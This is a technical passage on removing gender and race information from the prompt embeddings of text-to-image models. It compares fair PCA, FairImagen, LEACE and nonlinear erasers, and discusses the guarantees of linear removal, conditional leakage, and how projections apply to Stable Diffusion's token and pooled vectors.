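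4. The sum is a multiple of $\mu_1-\mu_0$, the difference between the group averages, so $U^\top\mu_1=U^\top\mu_0$.

Zero covariance with every linear function is thus the same condition as equal group averages.

To find the best $U$, the algorithm first computes an orthonormal basis $R$ for the space orthogonal to the difference between the averages. It then runs ordinary PCA in that space to get a matrix $\Lambda$, and returns $U=R\Lambda$. The algorithm can keep at most $D-1$ directions for two groups, and generally at most $D-G+1$ for $G$ groups. If it keeps all $D-1$, mapping the reduced embedding back to its original size gives the plain projection $I-uu^\top$. With a smaller $k$, the algorithm also deletes directions unrelated to the group.

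Fair PCA depends heavily on its training prompts. It equalises the average embeddings of the male and female prompts, so any other difference between the two sets is treated as gender. It also keeps only the directions in which the training prompts vary most, which may leave out details that matter for other prompts.

### FairImagen's penalty and compression

Fu and colleagues describe FairImagen's projection as lying in the null space of the group matrix $B$, but the objective they give only penalises the group component:

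$$\min_{P^\top P=I}\;-\mathrm{Tr}(P^\top\Sigma_XP)+\lambda\|BP\|_F^2$$

In this formula, $P$ is a $D \times d$ matrix whose columns are the directions to keep, and $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the variation along the kept directions. The second term, the sum of the squared entries of $BP$, measures how much of the group averages those directions retain. To edit a prompt, the program multiplies its embedding by $PP^\top$.

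The two terms combine into $-\mathrm{Tr}\big(P^\top(\Sigma_X-\lambda B^\top B)P\big)$, so the solution keeps the $d$ eigenvectors of $\Sigma_X-\lambda B^\top B$ with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variation along its eigenvector minus the group penalty for that direction. A large penalty ranks the group directions last, but whether the method deletes them depends on $d$. If $d=D$, it keeps every direction, however large $\lambda$ is.

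The penalty also depends on how many prompts each group has. With the uncentred labels in the published formula, each row of $B$ is a sum over one group's prompts. A group with three times as many prompts has a row about three times as long, so its squared penalty is about nine times as large. Row length would not matter under a strict null-space condition.

When $d$ is much smaller than $D$, FairImagen compresses the embedding as well as removing group directions. Fu and colleagues varied $d$ from 200 to 2,000. Stable Diffusion 3's built-in pooled embedding has 2,048 numbers, so if the matrix acts on that vector, keeping only 200 components would discard about 90% of its directions. Smaller values of $d$ generally gave more balanced images, most clearly when the method targeted gender or race alone. They also lowered image quality and the match between image and prompt. Larger values could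 bring the skew back. When the method targeted gender and race together, the two balance scores sometimes moved in opposite directions.

Fu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that nonlinear biases are more likely in higher-dimensional spaces. There are at least two simpler explanations. With a soft penalty, a larger $d$ can reintroduce group directions. Strong compression could also make images more balanced by removing some of the information about the occupation, since a less clear representation of "firefighter" would evoke the stereotype less strongly. Running ordinary PCA with the same $d$ and no group penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from compression alone.

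The size of the training set also limits how many directions PCA can rank. For example, 500 prompts can vary in at most 500 directions, so if $d$ is 2,000, PCA has no basis for ranking most of the directions it keeps.

### The smallest possible change

Many matrices make the group averages equal. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, gives the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance between the original and the edited version:

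$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The factors work from right to left:

- The program subtracts the overall average $\mathbb{E}[X]$.
- $W$ "whitens" the result, which rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
- $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ keeps only the part that is correlated with the group labels. The matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between the embedding and the labels.
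- $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and the program subtracts what is left from the original embedding.

For two groups, with $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the embeddings, this simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

(If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse is used instead.) Like a plain projection, the edit moves an embedding along the difference between the averages, but the distance depends on all the coordinates. This makes it an oblique projection, which does not move each point perpendicularly onto the null space. An orthogonal projection gives the nearest point in a fixed subspace, but *LEACE* only requires equal group averages, which allows a smaller edit.

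In the example, this moves both "male CEO" and "female CEO" to (2.6, 1, 4), and both versions of "nurse" to (1.4, 1, −4). The group averages are then equal. But the neutral prompts "CEO" and "nurse" were already at those two points, so the edit doesn't move them. They keep their male and female leans because those leans are predictable from the occupation, and the method attributes them to the occupation instead of the gender label. A plain projection with the midpoint restored would move both gender coordinates to 2.

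That could be a serious drawback for image generation, because the user wants to remove the lean of neutral prompts. The tests in *LEACE* use language models, not image generators, so they don't show whether this happens with real prompt embeddings. The formula also requires estimating the full covariance matrix, which has about 295,000 distinct entries for an embedding of 768 numbers. A set of 160 prompts, such as 80 occupations in a male and a female version, is far too small to estimate it well.

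### Choosing the training prompts

With every estimator, the estimated gender direction can include occupation if the training prompts are unbalanced. Suppose the set in the example contains three copies of "male CEO", one of "male nurse", one of "female CEO" and three of "female nurse". The difference between the male and female averages is then (2.6, 0, 4) instead of (2, 0, 0), and about 70% of its squared length comes from occupation.

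Projecting out this direction and restoring the midpoint shrinks the difference between "CEO" and "nurse" in the third number from 8 to 1.8, but "male CEO" and "female CEO" are still 84% as far apart as before. The neutral "CEO" ends up with a gender coordinate of 0.6 and "nurse" with 3.4, so each occupation now leans toward the opposite gender, and more strongly than before. This happens even though the set contains four male and four female prompts. To prevent it, each occupation needs to appear equally often with each group.

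Matched pairs guarantee this. If some occupations have more prompts than others, we can compute the difference between groups within each occupation and then average those differences. FairImagen's training prompts vary the scene but need not come in pairs. Real biographies can't be paired, and gender and occupation tend to be correlated in them.

The prompts should also name the kind of content the method must preserve. Chuang and colleagues tested this by removing hair colour from their prompt pairs, so that the prompts described only a man or a woman. Worst-group accuracy on hair colour fell from 82.2% to 52.8%, well below the unmodified encoder's 75.9%. In the same test on bird photographs, omitting the type of bird lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 57.5%. For occupational prompts, this suggests estimating the gender direction from "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a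 female doctor" rather than from "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female".

The wording of the pairs should vary as well. All of Chuang and colleagues' gender pairs for image generation follow the pattern "A photo of a male [profession]". The matrix may therefore reflect the difference between the words "male" and "female" in one position in one sentence. Adding pairs with "man" and "woman", "he" and "she", and other sentence structures would make the direction depend less on a single phrase.

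Some group words are ambiguous. Chuang and colleagues warn that a model could treat "white" or "black" as the colour of the photograph, although the race prompts they list use both words. The embedding of "a white painter" could also include a meaning related to paint. Using several terms for each group would make these unintended meanings more likely to average out.

A held-out test should therefore cover new wordings as well as new occupations. Chuang and colleagues measured the fall from 0.54 to 0.16 on unseen occupations in the same sentence pattern, and several of those occupations are similar to ones in the training set. The test list includes "civil engineer", "biologist" and "web developer", while the training list includes "engineer", "marine biologist" and "software developer". The result shows that the matrix works for similar jobs in a familiar sentence, but not how well it would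 work for "portrait of someone who repairs bicycles".

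## What does linear removal guarantee, and what survives it?

Most of the estimators in the previous section are designed to give male and female prompts the same average embedding. When they succeed, the embeddings have linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can guess the group from an embedding better than a constant guess that gives every prompt the same answer. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear predictors. An image generator is not linear, and group information can remain in the embeddings even when the averages are equal.

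### Why equal averages are enough for linear readers

A linear predictor gives an embedding $x$ the score $b+w^\top x$. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the true labels. *LEACE* defines linear guardedness for every convex loss. A loss is convex if the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Squared error and logistic loss, which many classifiers use, are both convex.

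For two groups with average embeddings $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, linear guardedness is equivalent to $\mu_1=\mu_0$. The proof has two halves:

- **Equal averages give guardedness.** Take any linear predictor and replace each person's score with the average score of their group. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the average loss. If both groups have the average embedding $\mu$, both average scores are $b+w^\top\mu$. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor.
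- **Guardedness gives equal averages.** Let $p$ be the share of examples in group 1. Under the logistic loss, the best constant guess gives everyone a probability of $p$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that point is $-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. If the averages differ, a small step of $w$ towards $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, so a linear predictor can beat the constant guess.

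A matrix $P$ therefore produces linearly guarded embeddings exactly when $P(\mu_1-\mu_0)=0$. Adding the same vector to every embedding afterwards, such as to restore the midpoint, does not weaken the guarantee. A matrix of zeros also satisfies the condition, so the guarantee does not measure how much of the prompt is left.

Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection does not satisfy the condition when it only shrinks the group component. In the earlier example with $\lambda=500$, it divides the gender coordinate by 2,001, and a linear predictor can undo this with a weight 2,001 times as large. Kleindessner and colleagues use a similar effect to trade some fairness for accuracy. They append a scaled-down copy of the ordinary PCA embedding to the fair one. The copy contains all the group information that ordinary PCA kept, but a model trained with a penalty on large weights can hardly use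 it. An image generator can't enlarge its weights either, because it was trained before the embedding was edited. A shrunken signal may therefore have little effect on the images even though the formal guarantee fails.

### Fitting data, losses and labels

The guarantee holds for the examples used to compute the averages. New prompts have slightly different averages, so some linear signal can return. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the original signal is strong, the squared difference that remains on new data, measured after whitening, grows with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ is the number of fitting examples, so doubling $n$ roughly halves it.

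Sets of a few hundred prompts are small by this standard, since an embedding has 768 numbers or more. Matched pairs help, because subtracting one embedding from the other cancels most of the variation that would blur the estimate. Testing on the prompts used to fit the edit can't reveal the problem, because after an exact edit, a linear classifier trained and tested on those prompts performs at chance by construction.

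The guarantee also covers a linear classifier's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose that after an edit, half of group 1 has the coordinate −1, the other half has +1, and everyone in group 0 has 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained with logistic loss makes a constant guess. But the linear rule "group 1 if the coordinate exceeds 0.5" correctly identifies half of group 1 and all of group 0, so it is right 75% of the time when the groups are equal in size.

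The guarantee covers only the groups in the labels. If an edit is fitted on "male" and "female" prompts, the guarantee doesn't extend to race, age, or people whom neither word describes. It also doesn't directly cover neutral prompts such as "a photo of a nurse", which have no group label.

### Equal averages can hide different groups

Unlike a linear classifier, a nonlinear one can separate the groups perfectly in the example with −1, +1 and 0, because the absolute value is 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0. Further projection can hide this difference only by deleting the single coordinate.

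Image generators contain many operations that could pick up such a pattern. Attention, for example, turns its matching scores into weights by applying the exponential function, which is nonlinear. If such a score were the coordinate in the example, both groups would have an average score of 0. After the exponential, the averages would differ again, at about 1.54 for group 1 and 1 for group 0.

In one special case, making the group averages equal removes all information about group from the embeddings. Kleindessner and colleagues assume that each group's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve, and that both groups have the same covariance matrix. Because a Gaussian is determined by its average and covariance, the two distributions become identical once the projection makes the averages equal. No function of the projected embedding can then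 distinguish the groups.

If the covariances differ, this argument fails. The same paper used fair PCA to reduce two simulated Gaussian groups with very different covariances from ten dimensions to two. The resulting groups had the same centre but visibly different shapes. A variant that also tries to match the covariances made the groups overlap. An exact match may be impossible, for example when one group varies more than the other in every direction, so the variant first discards the directions in which the covariances differ most.

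An experiment on Adult Income, a dataset for predicting people's income, compressed 97 features to ten and measured the gap between two demographic groups in the rate of positive predictions. Fair PCA reduced this gap from 0.18 to 0.04 for a linear classifier, but left it at 0.16 for a nonlinear one. Discarding about half the directions to match covariances reduced the nonlinear gap to 0.09, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 86.9%. It also reduced the linear gap to zero, but the linear classifier was probably predicting the larger income class for everyone, since its accuracy of 75.1% equals that class's share of the data.

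Linear removal can work well even if prompt embeddings are not Gaussian. If naming a gender shifted every occupation's embedding by exactly the same vector, projecting out that vector would make the male and female embeddings in each matched pair identical, and no classifier could recover the gender from them.

Real shifts vary. Chuang and colleagues' results suggested that about 9% of the squared distance between male and female versions of an occupation is specific to that occupation. To see how this part could survive, suppose these are the third coordinates of four prompts after projection:

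| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Nurse | −4.3 | −3.7 |

The male and female averages are both 0, so the prompts are linearly guarded in this coordinate. But the male prompts are always more than 4 from zero, and the female prompts are always less than 4 from zero. Matched pairs don't prevent this, because the gender difference has opposite signs in the two occupations.

### Leakage within an occupation

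Group information can also survive when the training prompts link gender to occupation. Let $z$ be 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0, and let $w$ be 1 for one occupation and 0 for another. Suppose 80% of the prompts for group 1 have $w=1$, compared with 20% for group 0. Now consider the coordinate

$$x=z-\tfrac{5}{3}w$$

| | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | −2/3 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2/3) = −1/3 |
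| Group 0 | 0 | −5/3 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5/3) = −1/3 |

The group averages are equal, so $x$ is linearly guarded. But within each occupation the groups are exactly 1 apart, so a linear rule is enough to recover the group from $x$ when the occupation is known. This is conditional leakage, meaning group information that remains within one category after the overall averages are equal.

Projection can produce such a coordinate by itself. If embeddings are pairs of numbers $(z,w)$ and the group averages are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), the averages differ by (1, 0.6). Projecting out this difference leaves only the component along the orthogonal direction (0.6, −1), which is proportional to $0.6z-w$ and therefore to $x$. The projection shrinks the distance between the groups within each occupation from 1 to about 0.51, instead of removing it as intended.

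Balanced training prompts avoid this case. If half of each group's prompts have $w=1$, the averages are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and their difference is (1, 0). Projecting out this difference removes $z$ and leaves $w$ unchanged, so the two groups have the same embeddings within each occupation. Shares other than half also work, as long as they are the same for both groups.

He and colleagues prove that if more men than women hold one of two occupations, an edit can make the male and female average embeddings equal only by either destroying the linear signal for occupation or leaving some linear gender signal within at least one occupation. This is because an embedding that separates the occupations linearly and contains no gender information beyond what occupation implies must have different male and female averages. People who write prompts can avoid the imbalance by choosing equal shares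 of men and women for each occupation, but people who study photographs of real people may have to accept it.

The table of CEOs and nurses shows that balance does not rule out every form of conditional leakage. Another example from the same paper shows that leakage can remain even after perfect nonlinear erasure. Let the group $z$ and the occupation $w$ be independent coin flips, and let the edited embedding be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The embedding is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either group, so no classifier can use it alone to predict the group better than chance. Together with $w$, however, it determines the group. This matters for image generation because the rest of the prompt embedding normally reveals the occupation.

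The same paper's clearest real-data example uses embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, while hiding whether a chest tube is present. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, an even stronger association than in the example above. He and colleagues applied the LEACE edit to embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image encoder for X-rays, and scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

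After the edit, a classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. A comparison with the diagnosis alone would miss this remaining information, because the best classifier given only the edited embedding scored 0.804, while knowing the diagnosis alone would give 0.886. The edit also made the diagnosis much harder for a linear classifier to detect, lowering its score from 0.907 to 0.731.

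The proposed remedy, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of over the whole dataset. It restored the linear diagnosis score to 0.865. The score for detecting the tube within a diagnosis barely changed, at 0.767, because nonlinear information remained. The equivalent for prompts is to estimate the gender direction within each occupation, as matched pairs do.

### What classifiers recover after removal

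Before the image methods appeared, researchers had already warned that linear debiasing leaves information behind. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings and concluded that they mostly hid the bias. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected it, and a classifier could recover it from their embeddings. This can happen when words have more in common than a gender coordinate. For example, deleting that coordinate from "nurse" and "receptionist" still leaves them near each other and far from "engineer".

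This finding matters for neutral prompts, because an embedding that still identifies a nurse still evokes the stereotype. Preventing this would require removing the occupation from the embedding.

In practice, linear removal can also leave linear signal behind if it removes too few directions or poorly chosen ones. Zhao and colleagues used their classifier-based method, SPD, to remove 1, 5 or 10 directions from CLIP embeddings of FairFace photographs, then trained linear classifiers on the resulting embeddings. Each column of the table below gives the accuracy for one attribute after SPD removed directions for that attribute.

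| Directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
| Random guess among all classes | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing ten directions still leaves gender accuracy 9 points above a random guess. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that linear signal may remain after removing only a limited number of directions. Equalising the averages of the seven race groups could take removing up to six directions, and equalising those of the nine age groups up to eight. This may be why removing one direction hardly affected race or age.

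Guardedness compares a predictor with the best constant guess, so that is a better baseline than the random guess in the last row. If one class is larger than the others, always naming that class is more accurate than guessing at random. Accuracy for age barely changed between five and ten directions, so it may already have reached the accuracy of the best constant guess at about 30%.

These tests don't cover nonlinear classifiers, which recover far more. He and colleagues tested four image encoders, including CLIP, on about 160,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA. For each of 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, they treated one attribute as the task and erased the other with LEACE. They then trained classifiers on the edited embeddings of people whose photographs had not been used to fit LEACE. The table gives the range of average scores across the four encoders.

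| Classifier for the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the fitting data | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

Among photographs with the same task label, the best classifiers scored between 0.860 and 0.900. By this measure, between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage survived. Most of it was nonlinear, since a linear classifier that was also given the task label scored only 0.579 with CLIP. The invented example with $x=z-\frac53w$, which a linear rule can exploit, therefore illustrates only a small part of the surviving leakage in these photographs.

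Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, report milder leakage for CLIP embeddings from the same dataset. After LEACE and two other erasers, a small neural network predicted the erased attribute with accuracy only 4 to 7 percentage points above the best constant guess. The two results are compatible because accuracy can't rise far above a constant guess when an attribute is rare, and each test in *MANCE* used only 1,200 training photographs. A classifier trained on so little data may miss patterns it would find with more.

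These studies all tested image embeddings, which vary with pose, lighting and background. The results show that linear removal can leave a large nonlinear signal in CLIP's image embeddings, but we can't infer from them how much remains in the embeddings of short prompts. Less might remain in the embeddings of matched prompts, because many of them differ by nearly the same shift.

Researchers train the classifier on the edited embeddings, so it can learn to use whatever pattern remains. The generator learned from unedited embeddings and can't adapt to the edit. A successful classifier therefore shows that group information is still present, but not that it affects the images. Even when the classifier performs at chance, the images may be unbalanced because the generator has learned its own defaults.

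### Nonlinear erasers and their cost

Nonlinear erasers try to make the whole distribution of embeddings the same for every group. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why it is not enough to map each embedding into a much larger space of nonlinear features and apply linear removal there. This protects only against readers that are linear in the new features, so a reader that combines those features nonlinearly can still find the group. The problem would disappear if the features were approximately Gaussian, for much the same reason as in the special case above.

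*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) keeps the edit linear. Its method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' distributions nearly identical. It measures the remaining difference by comparing the similarity of embeddings within each group with the similarity between groups. Because a projection can only delete directions, hiding a nonlinear pattern may require deleting every direction that contributes to it.

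One test of LEOPARD used about 400,000 biographies from Bias in Bios, each represented by a 768-number embedding from the language model BERT. A nonlinear classifier correctly identified gender from 99.4% of the original embeddings and occupation from 80.0%. LEOPARD then kept only 150 of the 768 directions, which reduced gender accuracy to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the same gender, but also reduced occupation accuracy to 65.5%.

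Obliviator, a method from Akbari and colleagues, instead trains a series of small neural networks. Each is trained to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the embedding and the group while preserving other information. With suitable settings, this measure is zero only if the two are fully independent. In their tests on the biographies, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear gender classifiers to chance, but occupation accuracy also fell as it removed gender information.

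*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a more recent method that loses less information. It trains an encoder to turn each embedding into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the embedding from the code and the group label. A penalty discourages any dependence between the code and the group. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code can omit it but must contain everything else in the embedding.

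A theorem shows that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of the group, no reader can recover the group from the code, and the code retains all the other information. The proof assumes that the group is independent of the other content. This assumption fails for biographies, since some occupations have many more women than others, but it would hold for a balanced set of matched prompts. Real training only approximates perfect rebuilding and full independence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these results for any particular trained model.

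The table below shows the results for BERT embeddings of the biographies. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three, which are approximate, come from Simai and colleagues.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | 56% | 56% |
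| Obliviator, with occupation labels | 56% | 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | 56% | 74% |

The two papers each trained their own classifiers, so small differences between the first three rows and the last three mean little. The 18-point gap between the encoder-decoder and the version of Obliviator that also lacks occupation labels is large enough to matter, and both results come from the same study.

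The loss from erasure also depends on the embeddings and the training data. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from the biographies with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy when they used embeddings from DeepSeek-7B, a larger language model, and had occupation labels available. They infer that much of the loss from erasure reflects how a particular model entangles gender and occupation, rather than an unavoidable link between them. They also erased a label for dialect, which served as a proxy for race, from embeddings of tweets. The loss grew as they distributed the dialect label more unevenly between happy and sad tweets, which is another reason to balance training prompts.

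Most of these methods would be hard to use with an image generator, which expects vectors of a fixed size in the format it was trained on. Obliviator may change the number of coordinates, as Avitan and colleagues point out. The method of Simai and colleagues also encodes the embedding in a new format. Their decoder can convert it back, but it needs a group label, which puts a group back into the embedding. LEOPARD would fit because it produces an ordinary projection matrix, but deleting four fifths of the directions could remove much of the detail in a prompt.

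MANCE, a method by Avitan and colleagues, keeps the original format. It repeatedly trains a nonlinear classifier to predict the group, then moves each embedding slightly to make the group harder to detect. It moves embeddings only along directions in which nearby unedited embeddings vary. This is meant to keep edited embeddings similar to natural ones, which might also make them suitable for a generator trained only on natural embeddings.

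Tests of MANCE covered 13 language models and three concepts, including gender in the biographies. Each eraser could reduce accuracy on other information, such as occupation, by at most 1 percentage point. After LEACE alone, a nonlinear classifier beat a constant guess by an average of 19.1 points. Adding MANCE reduced this to 1.5 points. However, MANCE has no formal guarantee, and editing the biographies took about eight minutes on a high-end graphics processor, compared with seconds for LEACE. MANCE also has to search for neighbours again for every embedding at every step, whereas a projection applies the same matrix to every prompt.

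## How is the projection applied to pooled and token-level embeddings?

The guarantee of linear removal covers one vector per prompt, but an image generator receives a vector for each token position, and some generators also receive a pooled vector. Anyone applying a projection must therefore decide which vectors to edit and whether the same matrix works for all of them.

### FairImagen's procedure

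Fu and colleagues fit one matrix, $PP^\top$, on the pooled embeddings of their training prompts and reuse it for every new prompt. To generate an image with Stable Diffusion 3, FairImagen takes these steps:

1. Encode the prompt as a table of token vectors $E$ and a pooled vector $\bar E$.
2. Project the pooled vector, $\bar E'=PP^\top\bar E$.
3. Project every token vector with the same matrix, $E'=E\,PP^\top$.
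4. Add noise to the pooled vector only, $\bar E''=\bar E'+\epsilon\,\delta\,\nu_g$.
5. Pass $\bar E''$ and $E'$ to the generator, which then runs as usual.

In step 4, $\nu_g$ is the average embedding of group $g$ minus the overall average. The program samples the size $\delta$ from the dot products of real group prompts with $\nu_g$, and the user sets the strength $\epsilon$. The paper gives no rule for choosing $g$, but drawing each group equally often would fit the aim of balanced images.

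In the running example, male prompts average (3, 1, 0) and female prompts (1, 1, 0), so $\nu_g$ is (1, 0, 0) for men and (−1, 0, 0) for women. The average $\delta$ is 3 for men and −1 for women. At $\epsilon=1$, the noise adds (3, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 0) on average, which gives the projected embedding a typical male or female gender coordinate. The match is exact only because $\nu_g$ has length 1. The formula doesn't rescale $\nu_g$, so doubling its length would make the added component four times too large unless $\epsilon$ were reduced.

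### The vectors Stable Diffusion 3 expects

Fu and colleagues describe the pooled vector as the average of the token vectors, with the same number of coordinates as each of them. But according to the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), that model's pooled vector joins the summary vectors of two CLIP encoders, which have 768 and 1,280 coordinates, into one with 2,048. CLIP takes each summary vector from the end marker, the special token after the last word, rather than averaging over positions.

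Each token vector has 4,096 numbers, twice as many as the pooled vector. Each of the 77 CLIP rows contains the two encoders' vectors, 2,048 numbers in total, followed by zeros to reach 4,096. T5 supplies another 77 rows of 4,096 numbers, so the full table is 154 by 4,096.

FairImagen's published steps can't run on Stable Diffusion 3 exactly as written, because a matrix built for pooled vectors of 2,048 numbers can't multiply token vectors of 4,096. The software must do something more, such as fitting a separate matrix for each kind of vector. Applying the pooled matrix to only the first 2,048 numbers of each CLIP token vector would make the sizes match, but the coordinates would still have different meanings, because Stable Diffusion 3 takes its CLIP token vectors from the encoders' second-to-last layer and its pooled vectors from the end of the encoders.

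Fitting one matrix on the average of all 154 rows would cause a different problem. Suppose the group direction is $(a,b)$, where $a$ covers the first 2,048 coordinates and $b$ the rest. Projection then turns a CLIP row $(c,0)$ into

$$\big(c-(a\cdot c)\,a,\;-(a\cdot c)\,b\big)$$

The second half of every CLIP row was zero during training, but after the projection it no longer is. Fitting separate matrices for the CLIP and T5 rows avoids this.

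Other models take different inputs, as the table shows. The FLUX.1 row is based on *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), and the Stable Diffusion 2.1 row is based on *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026).

| Model | Token-level embedding | Pooled embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77 × 768, from CLIP | None |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77 × 1,024, from CLIP | None |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 77 × 2,048, from two CLIP encoders | 1,280, from one of them |
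| Stable Diffusion 3 | 154 × 4,096, from two CLIP encoders and T5 | 2,048, from the two CLIP encoders |
| FLUX.1-dev | Up to 512 × 4,096, from T5 | 768, from CLIP |

Projection takes little compute even at the largest of these sizes. Multiplying 154 vectors of 4,096 numbers by a full matrix takes about 2.6 billion multiplications. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has about two billion weights, does roughly that many to process a few image patches in one pass. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it processes about 4,000 patches in each of 56 passes, two for each of the 28 denoising steps that Fu and colleagues use. Removing a single direction takes only about 1.3 million multiplications, because the program can subtract the component directly instead of using the matrix. Fu and colleagues ran their experiments on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, but the encoders and the generator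 account for nearly all of the memory use.

### What a matrix fitted on averages misses

Even when the sizes match, a projection matrix fitted on averaged token vectors can leave group information at individual positions. Suppose each token vector has two numbers, and changing "female nurse" to "male nurse" shifts the vector at "nurse" by (1, 1) and the vector at the end marker by (1, −1). The average shift is (1, 0). Projecting out that direction leaves a shift of (0, 1) at "nurse" and (0, −1) at the end marker. These shifts cancel in the average, but each vector still depends on gender and keeps half of its original shift's squared length.

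The generator can pick up this remaining signal because attention doesn't weight all positions equally. If an image patch gives "nurse" a weight of $a$ and the end marker a weight of $1-a$, the gender difference it receives is $(0,\,2a-1)$. The second component is zero at equal weights and 0.8 when $a = 0.9$. A pooled vector taken from the end marker, as in CLIP, would also keep a difference of $(0,\,-1)$.

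Treating every token vector as a separate training example doesn't solve the problem, because the male and female averages still differ by (1, 0). Removing every direction along which any position shifts would work, but in this example the two shifts span the whole plane, so nothing would be left. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average shifts at the 77 token positions span at most 77 of the 768 dimensions, so removing them all would delete up to about a tenth of the space from every token vector.

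Using a separate direction for each position removes less. It deletes only (1, 1) at "nurse" and only (1, −1) at the end marker. But "nurse" is the fifth word in "a photo of a nurse" and the second in "a nurse at work", so directions tied to position numbers work only for prompts with the same layout. It may be better to fit one direction for the word that names the person, another for the end marker and another for padding, though the program would then have to identify these positions in each new prompt.

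Fu and colleagues don't report how much gender information remains at each position after projection. One could test this directly by training a separate gender classifier on the edited vectors at each position.

### How a group word affects other positions

In the text encoder, attention copies information from a group word into the vectors at other positions. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two features of CLIP that determine which positions receive it. A causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the lack of a padding mask lets the padding after the end marker absorb information from the words.

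The prompts "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse" differ only in the group word. If each word is one token, CLIP gives the start marker and the first four words identical vectors in both prompts, because its causal mask prevents later words from affecting earlier positions. The other 72 positions can all carry gender. Of these, 70 are the end marker and padding, so an average over all 77 positions mostly reflects them and contains very little of the vector for "nurse". T5 has no causal mask, so even its vector for "photo" can change with the nurse's gender.

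The vector at CLIP's start marker is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain group information, but a projection matrix applied to every row still changes it. *Uncovering the Text Embedding* found that this vector has no meaning of its own but is indispensable for image generation, because the generator was trained with that same vector in place. Leaving the row unedited removes just as much group information and avoids giving the generator an input it wasn't trained on.

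*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) tested prompts whose end-marker vectors came from a different prompt. The end marker influenced the images more than the words did, although some details from the words survived, such as a blue colour. A projection applied only to the word "nurse" would therefore leave the end marker, an influential source of group information, unchanged.

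The evidence on padding is less consistent. *Padding Tone* (2025) replaced the padding vectors with ones from an encoded sequence of padding alone, using 500 prompts and ten images per prompt. The images from Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX hardly changed. Their distance from the normal images was 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 14.5 to 31.1 when the padding was kept and the words were replaced instead. But *STEDiff* (2026) cites two earlier studies as showing that padding vectors are crucial to image quality and too entangled for anyone to edit one concept alone.

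The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of padding. Some versions of Stable Diffusion pad the prompt with copies of the end marker, and *Padding Tone* treats CLIP's end marker as a special case. The end marker could matter a great deal even if the padding after it matters little. *STEDiff* found that later copies grow less similar to the first, especially in complex prompts, so a direction fitted at the end marker may not work for all of them.

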